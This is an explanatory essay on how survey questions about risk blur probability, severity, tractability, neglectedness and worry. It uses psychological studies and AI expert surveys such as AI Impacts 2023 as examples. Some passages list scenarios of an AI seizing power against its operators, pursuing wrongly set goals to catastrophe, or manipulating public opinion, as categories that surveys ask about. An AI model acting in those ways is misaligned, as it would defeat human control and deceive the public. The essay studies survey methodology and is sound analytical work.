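# How risk surveys blur probability, severity, tractability and personal concern

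## What a question about a risk can be asking

Risk surveys ask people to rate or rank possible future harms. Polling firms survey the general public, while academics and international bodies survey specialists. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a regular subject. The research group AI Impacts, for example, surveyed AI researchers about the technology's future in 2016, 2022 and 2023. People in governments, charities and newsrooms who decide how to divide money or attention may then use the results to judge which dangers come first.

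Whether the results can be used that way depends on what the respondents thought they were answering. Many surveys rely on a *concern item*, a question about how concerned the respondent is, or how much concern a risk deserves, without naming a criterion. Suppose one such item is "How concerned are you about criminals using AI to shut down hospital computers?", with the answers "not at all", "a little", "substantially" and "extremely", and five people choose "extremely".

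A security manager at a group of clinics expects several of these attacks every year and thinks most will be over by the evening. An intensive-care doctor thinks a serious attack is improbable, but is thinking of forty hospitals losing their systems on the same night. A software engineer chose the answer because a few cheap changes to backup systems would prevent most of the damage, and he thinks it absurd not to make them. A grant officer at a charity looked for people working on the problem and found almost nobody. A patient with an operation next week read a news story about such an attack and has slept badly since.

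The security manager based her answer on probability, the doctor on severity, the engineer on tractability and the grant officer on neglectedness, while the patient reported worry. If the news story was widely read, *salience*, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind, may have pushed up any of the five answers. The survey recorded all five identically, on an *ordinal scale*. The levels of such a scale have an order but no fixed distance between them, so nobody can say how much more "extremely" is than "substantially".

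### Probability

The probability, or likelihood, of a harm is the chance that a defined event happens within a stated period under stated conditions. If a question doesn't specify all three, two people with the same beliefs about the risk can give different numbers.

The most common problem is an undefined event. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a chance of about 1 in 10 that "unaligned artificial intelligence" causes an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) in the next hundred years. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the forum writer MichaelA could not work out what the figure covers. It presumably includes an AI system that seizes power against its operators' wishes. It is less clear whether it includes a system that faithfully serves a tyrant, one that tries to follow its instructions but makes a catastrophic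 mistake, or one that upsets the nuclear balance as a side effect of doing its job. If Ord left those cases out and they are not negligible, then he puts the total risk from AI higher than 1 in 10.

The probability of an event depends on the period considered. An event with a steady 1% chance each year has a chance of about 10% over ten years and about 63% over a century. Engineers therefore usually state probabilities per unit of time, such as per year, according to TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk*. Survey respondents may pay less attention to the period. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked one group of AI researchers how probable it is that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. They asked another group the same question with a limit of 100 years. The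 median answer was 5% in both groups, and the mean was 16.2% without the limit and 14.4% with it. The similar results could mean that most people had roughly a century in mind anyway, or that they took little notice of the period.

Another group in that survey estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI systems. This seems to be just one of several ways AI advances could cause that outcome, so it should not be more probable than AI advances causing it in any way. Yet the estimates were higher, with a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. Careful wording can make clear to respondents which event to consider, but it does not make their answers consistent.

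Finally, the answer depends on the conditions assumed, especially what people do in the meantime. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, tied every risk to a course of action or inaction. Their example was the ocean, which is the same hazard for everyone but a great risk in a rowboat and a small one aboard a liner. Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six if humanity takes significant steps against it, and at about twice that if humanity carries on as usual. So a respondent who answers 2% because they are sure regulators will step in, and another who answers 20% for the case where they don't, may have exactly the same beliefs about the world.

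### Severity and expected harm

Severity, or impact, is how much harm an event would cause if it happened. A survey question about severity has to include that condition, or respondents may factor in probability themselves. For example, if an event has a 1% chance of killing a million people, a respondent asked how serious the risk is may answer as though 10,000 lives were at stake. An analyst who then multiplies that answer by 1% gets 100 expected deaths instead of the correct 10,000, because both of them have discounted for probability.

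Even when a question tells respondents to assume that an event happens, the severity of the event can vary. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack on hospital computers that kills 100 people, a 1% chance of one that kills 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of one that kills a million, and that at most one of these attacks can occur. If an attack occurs, the most likely death toll is 100, the average is 10,000 and the worst is a million. Any of these would be a reasonable answer to "How severe would it be?", so question writers who want the average have to ask for it.

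*Expected harm* puts probability and severity together. It is each possible level of harm multiplied by its probability, then added up:

expected harm = (p₁ × x₁) + (p₂ × x₂) + … + (pₙ × xₙ)

Each x is a level of harm, and the p beside it is the probability of that level. For the hospital attack, the sum is 10 + 100 + 1,000, or 1,110 deaths, and nine-tenths of it comes from the outcome with a 1 in 1,000 chance. When only one level of harm is possible, the formula reduces to probability times damage, which is in euros per year if the probability is annual and the damage is in euros.

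Kaplan and Garrick thought "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk, because it equates a small chance of a great loss with a large chance of a small one. They preferred "probability *and* consequence". An analyst using their method lists the scenarios, each with its probability and damage, and draws a curve showing the chance of harm at or above each level. For the hospital attack, the curve would pass through 11.1% for 100 deaths or more, 1.1% for 10,000 or more, and 0.1% for a million or more. Their objection is fair, since someone deciding how many emergency beds to keep in reserve needs the curve and would learn little from the figure of 1,110 expected deaths. But anyone comparing two dozen risks at once will eventually want a single number for each, and a reader can at least see how expected harm was calculated.

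*Perceived risk* is the answer people give when asked how risky something is, whatever they base it on. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the phrase because it suggests that some absolute risk exists behind the perceptions, when on inspection the absolute risk always turns out to be another person's perception. They gave the example of a man in Los Angeles who saw no risk in reaching into his mailbox because he did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. Their example is about what the observer knows, but surveys add a separate problem. A respondent can know everything relevant and still leave the reader unsure whether "very risky" meant likely, deadly, or some mixture of their own.

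### Tractability, neglectedness and priority

For a funder, a risk's *priority* is how strongly it deserves the next unit of money, time or attention. Priority depends on two quantities besides probability and severity, so neither of them, nor their product, is enough to determine it.

*Tractability* is the share of a problem that a given proportional increase in effort would remove. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, asks what fraction of a problem we would expect to solve if the resources going to it doubled. An uncertain remedy counts at its expected value, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem scores the same as a certain 10% reduction.

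*Neglectedness* is how little effort already goes into a problem. The more neglected the problem, the larger the proportional increase from a given amount of extra effort. Ten million dollars is a 50% increase for a field that spends 20 million and a 1% increase for a field that spends a billion. People usually care about this because of diminishing returns, since those who start early take the best opportunities and leave harder ones for those who come later. *Strategic Cause Selection*, by the research funder Coefficient Giving, compares cancer with tuberculosis. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths but gets roughly a hundred times as much annual research funding, or about twelve times as much per death.

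In a talk on how to compare good causes, Cotton-Barratt (2016) called "neglectedness" ambiguous because some people use it to mean that an area *ought* to get more resources, and preferred "uncrowdedness" for the fact that few people work there. The grant officer in the hospital example may have meant either. If the officer meant the first, "neglected" was already a judgment about priority, so it can't also be a reason for that judgment.

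These quantities fit together in the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, which defines each as a ratio:

- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiply them and the units cancel. The share of the problem solved is on the bottom of importance and on the top of tractability, so it drops out. The proportional increase drops out between tractability and neglectedness in the same way. What remains is

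importance × tractability × neglectedness = good done ÷ extra dollar

For a risk, the good done by solving the whole problem is the expected harm this would prevent. Importance therefore includes both probability and severity, and a respondent who thinks hard about both has still considered only one of the three factors.

The framework comes from philanthropy. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Holden Karnofsky (2013) described the search by GiveWell Labs (later Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving) for causes with unusually little philanthropic funding relative to their importance and tractability. Owen Cotton-Barratt, at Oxford, worked out the version with ratios in late 2014, according to *ITN framework*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. 80,000 Hours then adopted it, calling its three factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. The framework has critics, and it suits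 problems with diminishing returns better than others.

80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, as "combating malaria" does beside "global health", and that anyone with a motive could raise or lower a problem's ranking by defining it more narrowly or more broadly. A survey whose list of AI risks puts "misuse" beside "voice-cloning fraud against pensioners" has the same defect in its design.

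The word "priority" is also ambiguous. Cotton-Barratt separates how much the world should spend on a problem in total from how valuable a little more spending would be now. If one goldfield is small with nuggets lying on the surface, and another is large and deep, the first digger should go to the small field and the next ten to the large one. Which field is the higher priority depends on whether the question is about the first digger or all eleven.

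Users of the framework also change their minds about how far to trust each part. Over the past decade, Coefficient Giving has come to put much more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which it found hard to assess because a cause that looks hopeless in its second year may become tractable by its fifth. Strictly speaking, no factor in a product can carry more weight than another, so the shift makes sense as a judgement about which estimates to trust. Two funders who share the framework and most of the facts can therefore still rank risks differently.

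### Three risks in four orders

The invented example below shows how much the answer can depend on the criterion. The probabilities cover the next ten years and assume spending stays at its current level. The last two rows give the effect of an extra $10 million.

| | Risk A | Risk B | Risk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 0.01% | 5% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,000 | 10 million | 100,000 |
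| Expected deaths | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Cut in expected deaths | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Deaths averted | 50 | 20 | 10 |

The three risks rank A, C, B by probability and B, C, A by severity. They rank C, B, A by expected deaths, but the reverse, A, B, C, by the number of deaths the extra 10 million dollars would avert. A funder who followed expected deaths and spent the money on C would save 10 lives, while spending it on A would save 50.

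The 10% cut in risk A can come about in more than one way. If the world now spends 20 million dollars on A, the new money is a 50% increase, and each 1% increase in spending removes 0.2% of the problem. If the world spends 100 million, the new money is only a 10% increase, but each 1% removes 1% of the problem. A is more neglected in the first case and more tractable in the second, but the money averts 50 deaths in both. The total is also the same whether the money lowers the probability of the event from 50% to 45% or the deaths it would cause from 1,000 to 900.

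Suppose a respondent rates A as the most concerning risk. They could be judging by probability or by deaths averted, since both put A first. A complete ranking would show which of the four criteria they used only if the reader knew that they believed the figures in the table, in which case each criterion would give a different order. In a real survey the respondent's beliefs are unknown, so any order of the three risks is compatible with any criterion. For example, somebody who ranks strictly by severity will also put A first if they think it could kill 20 million people.

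Averaging over more people does not solve this problem. Suppose four respondents accept every number in the table, but each ranks the risks by a different one of the four criteria. A comes first twice and third twice. B and C each come first once, second twice and third once. Each risk therefore has an average rank of exactly 2. An analyst would probably report that the experts are divided about the dangers, or see them as equally pressing, although the four agree on the facts and each answered a different question.

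### Feeling concern and judging it deserved

Worry is an unpleasant feeling about a possible harm, as distinct from a judgement of its probability or severity. The two often occur together, but a nervous flyer can worry while knowing that the flight is safe, and an astronomer can think dangerous asteroids merit a larger budget without worrying about them. Research on climate change has faced the same mixture for years. Van der Linden (2017), in *Determinants and Measurement of Climate Change Risk Perception, Worry, and Concern*, treats personal worry, general concern, perceived severity and perceived likelihood as related but not interchangeable components of a "hierarchy of concern". Kenny et al. (2025) warn that a lack of clarity about environmental concern is a political problem as well as a scientific one, because representatives who cannot tell where the public stands on climate change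 will find it hard to respond.

"I am concerned" describes the speaker, whereas "this deserves concern" is a claim about what is warranted, so evidence can count against it. Someone who says "I am concerned" may be insincere, but no fact about hospital computers could show the statement to be false. The patient awaiting surgery might well admit to being extremely concerned while knowing that the concern is out of proportion.

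Asking how much concern a risk deserves removes the respondent's own feelings from the question, at least on paper, but it doesn't separate the other criteria. The security manager, the doctor, the engineer and the grant officer could all still answer "extreme concern" for the same reasons as before. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether respondents thought a scenario especially disastrous, especially likely, or both.

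"Deserves" is also ambiguous between concern and effort. A probable and terrible event that nobody can do anything about surely deserves concern, in the sense that dread would be a fitting response. But it doesn't warrant more spending, except perhaps on research into whether it is really beyond help. A respondent could rate it "extreme" or "none" and defend either answer.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that experts' concern about a risk can differ from how severe they rate it. The paper covers 24 risks and uses a *Delphi study*, an expert survey in several anonymous rounds in which respondents see the group's answers and may revise their own. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when experts picked the three risks that most concerned them over five years, but twentieth in the severity ratings. Part of the difference may lie in who answered,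 since experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise but chose their top concerns from the whole list. The researchers suggest that the difference could reflect the salience of risks outside an expert's own field, or considerations that the severity scale did not fully capture.

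## What people mean when they rate a risk: the psychological studies

In the 1970s, psychologists began asking the public to rate risks, largely to find out why people feared some technologies far more than the death statistics seemed to justify. Most of their evidence concerns nuclear power, diseases and everyday products. These studies are relevant to AI surveys because their questions were often as vague as survey questions about concern. Researchers asked how risky something was without defining "risky", then checked which other judgments the answers correlated with.

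### Dread and unfamiliarity

The best-known approach is the *psychometric method*, in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers look for patterns in the ratings. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) used it to study 30 activities and technologies, from handguns and nuclear power to bicycles and home appliances. The participants were 76 members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation) and their spouses in Eugene, Oregon. Participants judging risk considered the risk of dying from each item, gave the least risky one a score of 10 and scaled the others against it, so that 20 meant twice as risky. The researchers also collected ratings of nine qualities, including whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether scientists understand it, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people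 can think about it calmly or dread it.

Many of these qualities were correlated. For example, participants tended to consider the same hazards involuntary, new and poorly understood. *Factor analysis* is a statistical technique that uses such correlations to replace a long list of qualities with a few combined scales, called factors. Fischhoff and colleagues found that two factors captured most of the differences between the 30 hazards.

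The same group later repeated the exercise with more hazards and more qualities, and Paul Slovic summarised the results in *Perception of risk* (1987). The two main factors were dread and unfamiliarity. A hazard scores high on dread when people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary, unfair in whom it harms and hard to reduce. It scores high on unfamiliarity when they see it as new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science. Perceived risk was more strongly related to dread than to unfamiliarity. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they rated it and the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

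Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on all the undesirable qualities. People were much more relaxed about X-rays, which also involve radiation, and about electricity from other sources. The League members and a group of college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while a small group of professional risk assessors ranked it 20th. The professionals ranked motor vehicles first and X-rays seventh, while the League members ranked X-rays 22nd.

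The researchers also asked for the number of deaths in an average year, and the League members and the students gave nuclear power their lowest estimates on the whole list. They expected about a hundred times as many deaths in a disastrous year, which was still well below the toll from cars in an ordinary year. So when they rated nuclear power the riskiest item, they weren't reporting expected deaths, even though the instructions had told them to consider the risk of dying. The professionals' ratings did follow annual deaths closely.

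Slovic accepted that lay people sometimes lack information, but he attributed the difference to their richer idea of risk, which includes legitimate values that a count of deaths leaves out, such as consent and fairness. Suppose that skiing and a chemical plant each kill ten people a year. The skiers chose to ski, but the plant's neighbours may never have agreed to the plant and may get none of the profit. It is reasonable to think that a regulator should give more attention to the deaths caused by the plant.

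This is a good argument for letting such values influence policy, but a rating of riskiness is a poor way to find out about them because it mixes values with mistakes of fact. A reader who sees "very risky" can't tell whether the respondent objects to the lack of consent or misunderstands how reactors work.

People tended to dread hazards that they thought were hard to reduce, and this quality is part of the dread factor. If ratings of AI risks follow the same pattern, a high rating may partly reflect low tractability, which would be a reason to spend less on a risk rather than more.

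### Catching a cold and getting AIDS

In *Consequences of perceived risk*, the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg (1999) questioned whether perceived risk is a good guide to what people want done. He asked people about trivial everyday risks and potentially fatal ones, and they rated some of the trivial risks as high as the fatal ones or higher. The risk of catching a cold, for instance, could be rated as high as the risk of getting AIDS. People's risk ratings mostly followed the probability of harm, but how much they wanted each risk reduced mostly followed the severity of the consequences. He found the same pattern in a second study, of home insurance customers.

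If this is right, asking survey respondents how large various risks are could produce a very different list from asking them which ones society should reduce. The second list would be closer to a list of priorities, but not the same, because people can want a risk reduced without knowing whether anything would reduce it.

Slovic (1999), in *Are trivial risks the greatest risks of all?*, blamed the results on the design of the studies, which asked about outcomes such as catching a cold, whereas the psychometric studies mostly asked about activities and technologies. Naming an outcome tells people roughly how bad it is, so when they are asked for its "risk" they have little left to judge except its probability. Most people are far more likely to catch a cold than to get AIDS, so if they are judging probability, they are correct to rate the cold higher.

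Slovic had a different complaint about the insurance study. One hypothesis is that people disregard a possible loss, and don't think about insuring against it, until its probability passes some threshold. The study could not test this because Sjöberg had asked about relatively probable losses. Slovic also pointed to an extensive literature in which both probability and severity influence protective behaviour, and perceived risk strongly predicts the desire to reduce risk.

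Sjöberg replied that many of these references were misleading or irrelevant, and added two new studies. This time he asked about the riskiness of activities as well as the risk of the unwanted events they can cause. Severity still influenced the demand for risk reduction more than the probability of the events or the riskiness of the activities did.

Slovic's explanation of the cold and AIDS ratings is convincing. The ratings show that people tend to give a probability when a question names an outcome, and they reveal little about how people rate something like nuclear power. But his point about wording does not refute Sjöberg's other finding, that people want the most action against the most severe outcomes. Someone who reads "risk" as probability can still want this, and Sjöberg got the same result when he asked about activities.

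How much more severity matters than probability is harder to say, because it probably depends on the list. Diseases on a list that runs from colds to AIDS differ enormously in severity, which gives severity more room to affect the answers. Studies of health behaviour often ask many people about one disease, and people who disagree about their chances of getting it may largely agree on how bad it would be. Likelihood can then matter more than severity. Harrison, Mullen and Green pooled such studies in 1992 and reported small average correlations with health behaviour, 0.15 for perceived likelihood and 0.08 for perceived severity. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.)

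AI surveys often list outcomes, such as mass unemployment, alongside technologies, such as facial recognition. By Slovic's reasoning, a respondent asked about the risk of each might give a probability for unemployment and a general impression of facial recognition. The survey would then rank the two answers against each other.

Asking whether probability or severity matters more does not show how people combine them. In *Conceptualizing and Measuring Risk Perceptions*, Weinstein (2003) complained that nearly all research on health behaviour reduces people's thinking about risk to one rating of probability and one of severity, and asked which other features of hazards people attend to. In an experiment published in 2000, he tested whether people multiply probability by severity, as the formula for expected harm does. Participants judged many hazards for probability, severity and how motivated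 they would be to protect themselves.

Probability and severity interacted, as they should if people multiply them. A terrible event that cannot happen calls for no precautions. But once a hazard seemed moderately probable, further increases in probability had surprisingly little effect on people's motivation. A respondent who thinks this way might give the same rating to a disaster with a 40% chance and one with an 80% chance, although doubling the probability doubles the expected harm.

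### One feeling behind several answers

Replacing a vague question with several precise ones may not be enough to remove the ambiguity. According to the *affect heuristic* hypothesis, people often answer a specific question about a hazard by consulting their general feeling that it is good or bad (their "affect"), which is quicker than weighing evidence. Somebody who dislikes pesticides may then rate their risks as high and their benefits as low without having thought much about either.

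Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argued in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that risk and benefit tend to go together in the real world. Beneficial activities can be safe or dangerous, but few activities are both dangerous and useless, because society would prohibit them. In surveys, however, the more beneficial people consider a technology, the less risky they tend to rate it. Earlier work by Alhakami and Slovic had linked this to whether people liked the technology.

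Another possible explanation was that people weigh risks against benefits and report the net result, whether the question asks about risk or benefit. That takes thought, so it should be harder to do in a hurry. If people rely on a feeling instead, hurrying them should strengthen the negative correlation between their risk and benefit ratings.

Finucane and colleagues tested this on 54 first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia. The students rated 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, for their risk and their benefit to Australian society. One group had 5.2 seconds for each answer, and the other had no time limit. For each item, the researchers correlated the risk and benefit ratings across the students in each group.

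The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks it was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without. The correlation was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items.

The groups had only 28 and 26 students, so the figures for single items are rough. The strength of the relationship also depends on the method of calculation. Finucane and colleagues calculated it in two more ways, leaving out cigarettes and solar power, whose ratings were extreme. When they correlated each student's own ratings across the remaining 21 items, the average was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. When they averaged all the students' ratings of each item before correlating them, the figures were −0.69 and −0.62. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals, so the relationship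 looks stronger than it is for most of them. Dread and unfamiliarity also came from group averages, so they may describe an individual respondent less well than they describe the public as a whole.

In a second experiment, Finucane and colleagues gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology and measured how both ratings changed. Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read texts that described either the risks or the benefits as high or low, and rated each technology again.

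Reading that the risks were high lowered ratings of benefit by about 1 point, and reading that they were low raised them by about 0.7. Reading that the benefits were high lowered ratings of risk by about 0.6, but reading that they were low made the technologies seem less useful without making them seem riskier.

Efendić and colleagues point out that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feeling is the cause. People may instead have inferred their answers from the information they read. They may also have understood "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", in which case the two questions were the same question with the scale reversed. Other research by Efendić found that ease of recall influenced risk judgments more than feeling did, which would make the problem partly one of salience. Under all these explanations, survey readers face the same practical difficulty, because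 information about one quantity can change people's ratings of another.

The same thing could happen with probability and severity. A respondent who dislikes AI may rate nearly every harm from it as both likely and severe. A correlation between the two ratings would not prove this, because some harms may really be both. But with floods, earthquakes and many other hazards, larger events are rarer. If respondents consistently rate the most severe harms on a list as the most likely too, they may not have judged probability and severity separately.

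### A single question or several

Researchers disagree about how to measure perceived risk. Wilson, Zwickle and Walpole (2019), in *Developing a Broadly Applicable Measure of Risk Perception*, reviewed existing measures and found that many were either generic or covered only probability. Their own scale measures feeling, probability and consequences separately. They tested it on hazards including unsafe behaviour, pollution and extreme weather. They found that perceived risk had several dimensions but depended largely on people's feelings about the hazard.

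Wilson and colleagues suggest that a single general question about risk may capture how severe people think the consequences would be and how they feel about them, but probably not how likely they think the consequences are. They also expect such a question to be less useful for understanding why people take precautions.

This looks like the opposite of Sjöberg's result, in which ratings of risk mostly followed probability. Slovic's criticism may explain the difference. Extreme weather can lead to many outcomes, so a person rating it has to imagine how bad things would get, whereas "catching a cold" leaves little to imagine. This is only a guess, since the studies also differed in other ways. If it is correct, even a small change in wording, from "the risk of a cyberattack" to "the risk of losing your hospital records in a cyberattack", could change whether people's ratings reflect probability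 or severity.

Surveys may need more than one question to measure probability. In *Extending a broadly applicable measure of risk perception*, Walpole and Wilson (2021) divided it into exposure, the chance that the hazard occurs, and susceptibility, the chance of suffering the consequences if it does. A hospital might be almost certain to face a cyberattack this year but, because it has good backups, very unlikely to lose any patients as a result. Someone who calls the risk "unlikely" could mean the attack or the deaths. Walpole and Wilson found that susceptibility helped to explain overall ratings of risk, by an amount that varied between hazards, and that feeling remained one of the main influences.

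Ganzach, Ellis and colleagues (2008), in *On the perception and operationalization of risk perception*, seem to recommend the opposite approach. They argue that the single question "How risky is the situation?" measures perceived risk better than a four-question scale. But the scale they criticised, which Sitkin and Weingart used in 1995 to study business decisions, is quite different from Wilson's. Respondents say whether a decision is an opportunity or a threat, whether it has potential for gain or loss, whether the situation is positive or negative, and how likely success is, and the researcher combines their answers into one score.

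Ganzach and colleagues illustrate the problem with two investments, a certain profit of $10 and a 50% chance of $100. The certain profit is plainly less risky, but most people would probably see more opportunity and potential for gain in the gamble, so the gamble would score as less risky on the four-question scale.

They then ran two experiments. In the larger one, 59 business students judged 12 investments with stated payoffs and probabilities. The researchers had chosen the investments so that the spread of the payoffs, a common measure of financial risk, was unrelated to the average payoff. Some students answered the single question and others answered three of the four questions from the longer scale. These were the average correlations:

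| | Spread of payoffs | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Single "how risky" question | 0.53 | −0.28 |
| Longer scale | 0.00 | −0.52 |

The longer scale mostly measured how profitable an investment looked, with high profits counting as low risk, and did not reflect the spread at all. The single question tracked the spread much better, although it too gave somewhat lower risk scores to profitable investments. It did less well in the smaller experiment, where 36 students rated eight investments that could each lose money. Its average correlation with the size of the loss (0.35) was no stronger than with the average payoff (−0.38).

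The students were given the payoffs and probabilities, which nobody has when rating the risks of AI. Ganzach and colleagues say that "risk" can mean different things in different situations. Ganzach had earlier found that trained financial analysts rated real assets as if high risk went with low return, although in the actual figures high risk went with high return.

Their results are therefore a good reason not to use Sitkin and Weingart's scale, but they don't count against Wilson's. Extra questions are useful when each one measures something the reader needs to know and the answers are kept separate. A survey that asks about probability, severity and feeling but publishes only the average loses this benefit.

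### Security professionals and likelihood

In *Individual preferences in security risk decision making*, De Wit, Pieters and van Gelder (2021) surveyed physical security and cybersecurity professionals, who assess risks for a living. They concluded that most seemed to ignore probability.

Survey respondents answered three kinds of question about the criteria they consider when they assess a security risk. The first was open-ended, and 87% named at least one kind of impact, while only 43% named likelihood. Respondents then rated the importance of each of 28 listed criteria. Likelihood came fourth, with 92% rating it very or extremely important. Finally, they had to choose and rank their top ten from the list. Only 34% included likelihood, which finished 11th.

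The percentages for other criteria also changed a great deal. Only 24% mentioned employee health and safety in answer to the open question, but 73% put it in their top ten after seeing it on the list.

These results don't establish that professionals ignore likelihood. The list contained 23 kinds of impact and only one entry for likelihood. A professional who always multiplies likelihood by impact might still have filled all ten places with kinds of impact, taking it for granted that each one has a likelihood. The survey also recorded how people described their assessments, not how they assessed an actual risk. The sample was small and self-selected. Of the 248 people who agreed to take part, 60% stopped at the open question, and 70 completed the ranking correctly.

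Even so, most of the professionals did not mention likelihood when describing their own work, though almost all of them called it important when someone else brought it up. Researchers who survey AI specialists therefore can't assume that experts will think of probability when they answer a vague question.

### Rating AI on several scales

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) applied the psychometric approach to AI. They asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about short scenarios, ranging from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 scenarios for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value.

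On average, the experts considered the scenarios more likely than the public did, but less risky, more beneficial and more positive overall. If the survey had asked only how concerned people were, the experts would probably have seemed less concerned, and a reader might have wrongly assumed that they thought the scenarios unlikely. The two groups were fairly close on AI making medical diagnoses and on criminal use of AI, but further apart on AI deciding legal cases and making political decisions.

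The experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did when they judged a scenario's overall value. An expert and a member of the public could therefore agree on how risky and beneficial a scenario was but disagree about whether it was good.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the same research group, reports that the overall value the public gave a scenario depended almost entirely on its perceived risks and benefits and had no clear relationship with its likelihood. People can reasonably judge how good or bad an event would be without considering whether it will happen. But a ranking of AI scenarios from best to worst can't then be used as a ranking by expected harm, because it leaves out probability.

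Measuring likelihood separately was an improvement, but respondents could still interpret "risk" in different ways. Some probably took it to mean severity, since another question covered likelihood. Others may have included likelihood in their risk ratings, in which case multiplying the two ratings would count likelihood twice.

The gap between experts and the public over AI resembles the older one over nuclear power. In 2007, Siegrist and colleagues compared 375 lay people with 46 experts and found a similar gap over nanotechnology, which they attributed to differences in values as well as knowledge. The affect heuristic could also explain the gap over AI. Academics who have chosen to work on AI presumably like it more than the average person does, and people who like AI in general would tend to rate its risks low and its benefits high, even if they knew no more about the individual scenarios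 than the public did.

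## The AI Impacts survey: how much concern does each scenario deserve?

Brauner and colleagues gave people separate scales for likelihood, risk and benefit. In October 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers to rate eleven scenarios on a single scale of concern. In the same survey, it also asked them for the probability of human extinction or something similarly bad. Journalists and political groups have since quoted both sets of answers, and some have been unclear about what each set measured.

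### The respondents and their questions

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They had 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The team offered each participant $50. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong opinions about risk would have no special reason to take part.

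To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues assigned many of the questions at random, so most respondents saw only some of them. About half of the respondents rated the eleven scenarios, and each respondent saw only one of three questions about extinction. Because the assignment was random and people nearly always answered the questions they saw, those who rated the scenarios are a fair sample of the respondents. However, the respondents may not be representative of AI researchers.

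The results came out as a preprint in January 2024 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, but they reflect opinions from October 2023. Some of those opinions had been changing quickly. The combined forecast for when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. The median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run impact, however, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

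The 2024 round should show how opinion changed after 2023, but its results do not seem to have been published. AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described them as "coming soon" in October 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked which rate of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one and 38% a faster one. The two questions differ too much to show how far opinion has moved, but the newer result is a reason not to quote the 2023 figures as current.

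### Eleven scenarios on one scale

In the concern item, 1,345 people rated how much concern each scenario deserved in the next thirty years, choosing from no concern, a little, substantial and extreme. The table lists the scenarios in order of how many people answered "extreme". The percentages combine "substantial" and "extreme", and a dash means the paper shows the result only in a bar chart.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
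|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion | 79% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Biased AI makes unjust situations worse | – |
| A powerful AI has wrongly set goals and causes a catastrophe | – |
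| People spend less time with each other and more with AI | – |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce humans' role in decisions | – |
| Near-full automation makes it hard to find meaning in life | – |

The order of the scenarios depends on which answers are counted. More people answered "extreme" for inequality than for dangerous groups, but more answered either "substantial" or "extreme" for dangerous groups than for inequality. Because the scale is ordinal, the answers can't show which order is right.

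A powerful AI system with wrongly set goals, the scenario closest to the usual fear about uncontrolled AI, came seventh when ranked by "extreme" answers. Its combined figure must lie between 30% and 71%, because every scenario exceeded 30% and this one was not among the top five. According to the preprint, six scenarios passed 50%, but the text does not name the sixth.

Seventh place doesn't show that researchers thought this catastrophe unlikely, or that they thought it less harmful than deepfakes. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a scenario might rank high as "especially disastrous, or especially likely, or both".

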